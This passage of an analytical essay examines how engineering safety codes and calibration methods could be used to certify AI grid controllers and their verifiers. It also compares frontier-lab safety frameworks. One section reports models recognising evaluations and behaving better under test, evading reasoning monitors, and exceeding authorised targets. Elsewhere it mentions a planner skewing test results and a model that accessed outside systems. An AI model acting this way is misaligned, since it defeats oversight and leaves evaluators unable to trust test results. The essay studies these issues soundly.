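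The high overall rate is less reassuring than it looks because it came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the harm.

Suppose, for example, that a guardrail assesses 950 mild actions and 50 dangerous ones, and overestimates the harm of 940 of the mild ones but only 10 of the dangerous ones. Its overall score is 95%, although it underestimates the harm of four out of five dangerous actions. The score is high because each action counts equally and most actions are mild.

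The pattern probably occurs because a guardrail with α near 1 relies almost entirely on the most plausible theory. Early in an episode that theory is often wrong, and a wrong theory tends to make every arm look typical. The guardrail then overestimates the harm of the mildest arms and underestimates the harm of the worst.

Experimenters can avoid being misled by scoring dangerous actions separately. A grid operator can't easily do the same, because she doesn't know the true risks. She could sort actions by their estimated risk, but then dangerous actions whose risk the verifier underestimates would be hard to notice among the thousands of harmless ones in the low-risk group.

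### What banks can and can't check

Banks have tested risk models against results for decades. A common measure is the 99% one-day loss limit, which a trading portfolio's losses should exceed on only 1% of days. A year has about 250 trading days, so if the model is accurate, losses should exceed the limit on two or three of them.

In 1996, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, published rules that allowed up to four exceedances in a year. Five to nine could increase the capital the bank had to hold, and with ten or more, supervisors would presume that the model was wrong. The test is sometimes wrong, but not so often that it is useless. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceedances, while a model whose limit is exceeded on 3% of days has about a 13% chance of four or fewer.

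The results can also show that a model is too pessimistic. An accurate model has an 8% chance of no exceedances in one year and less than a 1% chance of none in two. A bank that sees none for two years can conclude that its limit is probably too cautious.

International rules for loans use a much stricter standard, with capital meant to cover losses in all but one year in 1,000. Fifty years of results can't test whether a model meets that standard, because an accurate model would have a 95% chance of losses never exceeding capital in that time, and a model that understated the risk tenfold would still have a 61% chance.

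Passing a test of the 99% loss limit is weak evidence that a model's 99.9% limit is right, even over the same period. If daily losses follow a bell curve, the 99.9% limit is 1.3 times the 99% limit. If they follow a fat-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is 2.2 times the 99% limit. Two models can therefore match on every figure that a year of trading can check but give very different estimates for a disaster. Similarly, a grid operator's models can give the same demand forecasts but very different estimates for blackouts.

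Market prices are public, so a bank can calculate what a trade it refused would have lost. A grid operator can sometimes make a similar check. Suppose shutting the gas plant would cause a blackout only if the one remaining line failed. If the verifier refuses the plan and the line fails that evening anyway, the operator knows the plan would have caused a blackout. But this works only if shutting the plant doesn't change the line's chance of failing, and often it would, because the line would carry more power.

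### Substitutes for the missing outcomes

Simulated worlds are the cheapest substitute, and they provide data for all four cells of the table. Developers can simulate millions of evenings on a power grid, carry out the refused plans as well as the accepted ones, and count both kinds of mistake. But the simulator contains only the dangers that somebody programmed into it, so a danger missing from both the simulator and the world model, such as frozen gas pipes, won't lower the verifier's score.

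Testers can measure leniency on the real system by planting hazards. They write plans that they know to be dangerous, perhaps based on past blackouts, and mix them with the controller's own plans, with a block that stops the planted ones from being carried out. If the verifier catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate for hazards of that kind is probably below 1%. Like a proof load, this test finds gross faults well, but it can't establish a miss rate of 1 in a million.

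Reversible trials can show whether a verifier is too pessimistic. The operator picks some refused plans at random and carries them out in conditions where a failure would do little damage. For example, she could take the gas plant's output off the grid but keep the plant running, ready to take over within seconds. If the verifier gave each of 100 such plans a 5% chance of overloading a line and no line overloads, its estimates are almost certainly too high, because accurate estimates would lead to that result only 0.6% of the time. Trials can't test a claimed risk of 1 in 20,000, because ruling it out would take about 60,000 trials, and the operator can't try any plan whose failure would be irreversible.

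A more detailed model can recheck a verifier's refusals without anyone carrying out the refused actions. Teichgräber simulated 10,000 existing bridges designed to the Eurocode, then raised their traffic loads by 30%. The average yearly failure probability rose from about 1 in 20 million to 1 in 91,000. Reassessment with a detailed traffic model accepted 69% of the bridges, whose average failure probability was about 1 in 59 million, safer than the original target. The rejected bridges were about 2,000 times as likely to fail as the accepted ones.

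When Teichgräber used the detailed model to design new bridges with the old safety factors, the average failure probability was six times the target. Using it only to reassess bridges designed with the cruder model was safer, because many of the accepted bridges kept the extra strength that the cruder model had given them. An AI operator could similarly keep the pessimistic model for routine checks and use a detailed one to recheck refusals that would give up large benefits.

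His sensitivity analysis shows that even reassessment becomes risky when the detailed model's errors vary about as much as the standard model's. An AI team would have to show that its detailed model was substantially more accurate, which is hard if both models learned from the same data. I expect planted hazards and reversible trials to give better evidence where they are possible, because at least some of that evidence comes from outside the models.

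### Models that recognise tests

An AI system that recognises a test may behave better during it, whereas a steel beam behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a roof. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

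GPT-6 Astra often recognises tests, which casts doubt on this apparently large improvement. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

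The problem has since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the findings that the new model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

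If a planner can recognise tests without anyone detecting it, its good behaviour in those tests may be much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a planner behaves well in 1,000 test runs. If it recognised none of them as tests, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. If it recognised 41% and those runs are discarded, the limit rises only to about 0.5%. If it recognised 99% without anyone detecting it, only ten runs are informative, and the limit is about 26%. Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so the true rate of recognition may be higher than the measured one.

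The damage to a gatekeeper's test results depends on which part could recognise the test. A verifier that is a fixed proof-checking program handles a planted hazard like any other plan, but one built from a large neural network might not, which is a good reason to keep the verifier simple. The planner can still distort the results by proposing only mild plans during tests, so that the verifier is never tested on difficult ones. Testers can write the hazards themselves, but they would then miss those that only a capable planner would find.

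Reversible trials are harder for a planner to distort. If the operator chooses them at random after the verifier has refused a plan, the planner can't know when it proposes the plan whether the plan will be tried. But these trials only measure needless refusals. Estimates of leniency, where a mistake could cause a blackout, are still the most vulnerable to a planner that behaves differently when tested.

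## Which parts of the engineering method can be used for AI?

A committee writing an engineering code needs measured scatter, a clear boundary between failure and success, and an accepted older practice to match. Uses of AI range from those that have all three to those that have almost none. Ammann lists dozens of possible applications for ARIA's programme, including grid dispatch, stock management and software verification. The table compares these three applications with two harder cases.

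| Use of AI | Measured inputs | Clear limit state | Accepted practice to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a power grid | Years of demand, wind and equipment records | Yes, a blackout | Human control rooms |
| Managing stock | Sales and delivery records | Yes, running out | Existing ordering rules |
| Driving a car | Many for brakes, few for pedestrians' behaviour | Yes, a collision | Human drivers |
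| Verifying software | Few, because bugs are not random | Yes, if the specification is complete | Other verified software, for some components |
| Acting as a general agent among people | Few | No | None for the whole job |

Even a good match with human practice may set too low a standard. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than of deaths caused by human drivers.

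### A favourable case: reserve power on a grid

Suppose an AI controller decides how much reserve power to hold each evening, and the chance of running short must stay below 1 in 100,000. Forecast errors have a standard deviation of 40 megawatts for demand and 60 megawatts for wind. The largest plant supplies 300 megawatts and shuts down unexpectedly on 1 evening in 1,000.

If the two forecast errors are independent and follow bell curves, their combined standard deviation is √(40² + 60²), or 72 megawatts. Together they leave the grid more than 168 megawatts short on 1 evening in 100. With a reserve of 300 + 168 = 468 megawatts, the grid runs short only if the plant trips on such an evening, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000.

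At the design point, demand accounts for 52 of the 168 megawatts and wind for 116. This gives a rule with a separate factor for each source of uncertainty:

reserve = largest plant + 1.29 × (spread of demand errors) + 1.94 × (spread of wind errors)

These numbers also determine how pessimistic the world model is. The verifier checks each plan in a world where the largest plant has tripped, demand is 52 megawatts above forecast, and wind power is 116 megawatts below forecast.

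The operator can check every input. Twenty similar plants should trip about 73 times in ten years, which is enough to estimate the trip rate to within about 25%. The forecast errors that matter are mainly the worst 1 in 100, and three years of evening records contain about 11 of those.

Analysts can also use records to test the assumptions. If cold weather trips plants and raises demand, large forecast errors might occur on 10% of the evenings when a plant trips, instead of 1%. The real risk would then be ten times the limit, but analysts would notice because about seven of the 73 trips would coincide with a large error. If the errors followed a fat-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead of a bell curve, they would use up the whole reserve on 1 evening in 1,300 without any plant tripping. Ten years of records would have about a 94% chance of including such an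 evening.

Other quantities can't have a calibrated margin:

- Nobody knows how charging apps will respond to new price signals until the controller sends some. A small trial could supply the data.
- No record shows how often the planner will find a plan that exploits an error in the world model.
- The chance of an attack depends on the attacker and on the defences.
- Hazards that nobody has listed have no distribution.

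The system can be designed to depend less on these unknowns. Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers their combined behaviour. In one such design, the monitor checks only whether the backup could still recover the grid after the main controller's next step or two. The backup can be a simple program that engineers understand well, so the certificate depends much less on assumptions about the AI. Ammann also suggests planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees that can be checked, and people could still make the decision.

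### An unfavourable case: a general agent

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email, bank account and web browser and asks it to deal with suppliers. The company can still calibrate a margin for routine mistakes. If the agent makes 10,000 payments a month and 1 in 1,000 goes wrong, it should expect about ten wrong payments a month. With a cap of £100 per payment, a fund of £2,100 would cover the losses in more than 99.9% of months, provided the mistakes are independent. But if a single trick could fool the agent every time, the loss could reach £1 million in a month.

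The cap works because money is easy to count. Nobody has a function that is positive for acceptable persuasion and negative for manipulation, so an email that pressures a supplier's employee into a bad decision has no limit state. A committee would also struggle to list representative design situations, because users keep inventing new tasks. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI often accept this limitation and recommend the approach for fields with well-understood science, such as power grids, rather than for chatbots.

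Bloomfield and Rushby add that small risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. If an agent carried out 10 million tasks a day, each with a 1 in a million chance of seriously harming someone, it would seriously harm about ten people a day. Developers would therefore need to limit the total risk of the deployment as well as the risk of each task.

### What works without true probabilities

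Much of a building code would still be useful if nobody believed its failure probabilities.

A stated scope is the easiest part to borrow. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. A grid certificate could similarly cover one version of the controller in one region, up to a stated number of car chargers and within a stated temperature range. Outside those limits, the backup would take over. The limits should be easy to measure, as in a nuclear plant, where a few readings of pressure, temperature, flow and nuclear activity show whether the reactor is within its safe region.

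Standard design situations would let regulators compare controllers fairly. For example, a committee could require every grid controller to handle the coldest evening on record with the largest plant out of service. For general-purpose models, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend choosing representative applications and taking each one through the full safety process, including hazard analysis. This wouldn't cover everything a general agent might do, but it would show whether the proposed methods work on at least some realistic applications.

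Separate factors make a model easier to update. If a better forecast halves the spread of wind errors to 30 megawatts, the operator changes one term in the rule, and the reserve falls from 468 to 410 megawatts. The adjustment is imperfect, because the risk rises to about 1 in 70,000, but code committees accept such misses in exchange for a simple rule. Separate factors also show where each team has added pessimism, which makes it harder to add the same margin twice.

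A common scale lets a regulator rank designs even if the absolute numbers are wrong, because errors that affect every design equally cancel, as they do for beams. But a controller that used the same model to search for plans may score well partly because of the model's errors. The regulator should therefore score all controllers with a model that none of them has used.

Periodic revision lets a committee correct its mistakes, and a committee that collects incident reports from every operator can learn from more failures than any one company sees. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, recommends regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. That is much faster than the Eurocodes are revised, but still slow for AI. For a grid, a committee could review the list of design situations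 and the target every year, with the operator refitting more often between reviews.

### Alternatives where calibration fails

**Fixed robustness requirements.** Grid operators already follow a rule, much like the one-column test for buildings, that the system must survive the loss of any single large component, whatever the cause. Civil aircraft must meet a similar requirement that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. For an AI controller, the rule could be that no single false sensor reading and no single order from the AI may cause a blackout.

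The rule fails when several things go wrong together. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost a large wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators almost at once. The total loss was about 1.9 gigawatts, but the operator held only about 1 gigawatt in reserve, so more than a million customers lost power.

**The observational method.** Ground engineers can't examine all the soil under a site before they dig. The American engineer Ralph Peck set out this method for dealing with the problem in 1969. Engineers design for the most probable ground conditions and work out the worst conditions that the evidence allows. They decide what to measure during construction, predict the readings and choose in advance what to do if the readings differ. For instance, if they expect the wall of an excavation to move 20 millimetres, they might have extra props ready to install if it moves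 30.

An AI controller could start with 20 megawatts of batteries, so that even its worst order would be small compared with the 468-megawatt reserve. The operator would first write down how many plans the verifier should refuse each week and how large the forecast errors should be. If both stayed within limits for three months, the controller would get 100 megawatts. If they didn't, people would take back control.

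Staged deployment is already common advice for AI. The European Commission lists it among its examples of safety measures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for a hypothetical developer, proposes releasing a model to vetted users first, setting criteria for each further stage and keeping the ability to restrict access. But Peck warned against using his method where engineers can't change the design during construction. Releasing a model's parameters for anyone to download has the same problem, because the developer can't take them back.

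The method also depends on failures giving warning. An excavation wall usually moves before it collapses, but an AI system might behave well while it controls 20 megawatts and cause harm only when it controls much more. Increasing the system's control in stages limits the damage at each step, but good results at one step are weak evidence about the next.

**Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable.** Under British safety law, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second set of sensors would cut the yearly chance of a £200 million blackout from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The sensors would remove £100,000 of expected loss a year, so the operator should buy them if they cost £50,000 a year. The operator should probably buy them even at £250,000 a year, because British regulators have suggested that gross disproportion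 begins somewhere between 2 and 10 times the benefit.

This test needs an estimate of how much a precaution helps, but often only a rough one. If the sensors cost £5,000 a year, they would be worth buying even if the estimated benefit were ten times too high. Where nobody can estimate the benefit, regulators usually start from established good practice, but AI developers are still working out what that is for AI. The test applies to risks below an upper limit on what is tolerable, which society still has to choose.

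### What rules and companies now require

The EU code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can use it to comply with the AI Act. They define tiers for each risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and add a safety margin before deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission requires the margin to be "appropriate" and to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

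- The source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example if testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities.
- The safeguards may not work, for example if users get around them.

Developers must give details of their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, but the code doesn't specify a size or formula for them. Developers may also express a risk in words such as "moderate", and a margin on "moderate" could be interpreted in many ways. The code's examples of safety measures include techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", so a developer could use guaranteed safe AI to help meet the code.

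METR's template comes closest to calibration. Where evaluations are reliable enough, it proposes percentage margins based on how accurate past evaluations were, with larger margins for more severe risks. Where data on past accuracy don't exist, it relies on expert judgement. Suppose later tests typically score a model 22% higher than the first test did, and at most 56% higher in 95% of cases. A developer could then multiply each first score by 1.56. A model scoring 40 would count as about 62, and would fail if the danger threshold were 60. This margin covers errors in measuring what a model can do, but doesn't give the probability of harm.

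Company frameworks are less specific. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds that should warn staff before a model reaches a dangerous capability level. The gap between an alert threshold and the dangerous level is called a "safety buffer". Google may adjust the thresholds if AI progress makes the buffer too small, or if a model turns out to be still far from the dangerous level. In describing this process, Google explains when to change the buffer but not how to calculate it, and acknowledges that assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

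Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective computing power. The company chose that number because it planned to test its models after every fourfold increase, and did not link it to a probability of harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It requires risk reports every three to six months and explains that the company can't yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be needed.

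The 2026 policy also drops a commitment to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. A building code avoids this problem because it applies to every builder.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test.

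### Explicit assumptions or false confidence?

Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. An engineer who reads the grid model can notice that it assumes gas pipes never freeze. A monitor can compare the assumptions with new readings, and a rival company or a regulator can challenge them. It is much harder to find the assumptions behind a judgement that an AI system "seems safe" after testing.

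Defenders add that a pessimistic model needs only safe limits, such as an upper limit on demand, not exact predictions. Critics reply that such limits are available only in closed, well-understood settings. Elsewhere, they say, a limit wide enough to be true would forbid almost everything, and a narrower one would be a guess. Some critics also complain that advocates cite power grids when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but general-purpose AI when asked why guarantees matter. This criticism seems fair, since success on a power grid would be little evidence that anyone could model a company full of people.

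Critics object that a figure such as 1 in 100,000 creates false confidence because it looks like a measurement even when its inputs are guesses. Managers and ministers may remember the number and forget the assumptions. The word "guarantee" makes this worse, because few people outside the field will read it as "guaranteed if the model is right". A list of explicit assumptions also omits anything nobody thought to write down.

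Bloomfield and Rushby offer a partial remedy from the engineering of critical systems, where an assessment should state both how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are. An assessor might be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 100,000. The reader can then see that there is a 5% chance the risk is higher, possibly much higher. But the 95% is itself an expert judgement, and for a general agent it might have no better basis than the original figure.

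A standard without a number, such as "sufficiently minimized", can also create false confidence, and it is harder to prove wrong. The reserve calculation for the grid makes predictions that ten years of records could contradict, such as how often plants trip and how often forecasts miss by more than 168 megawatts. A probability that a general agent will cause a catastrophe implies few predictions that anyone could check in time. Publishing the assumptions for such a system is still worthwhile, but a regulator shouldn't base approval on a calculated probability falling below a limit.
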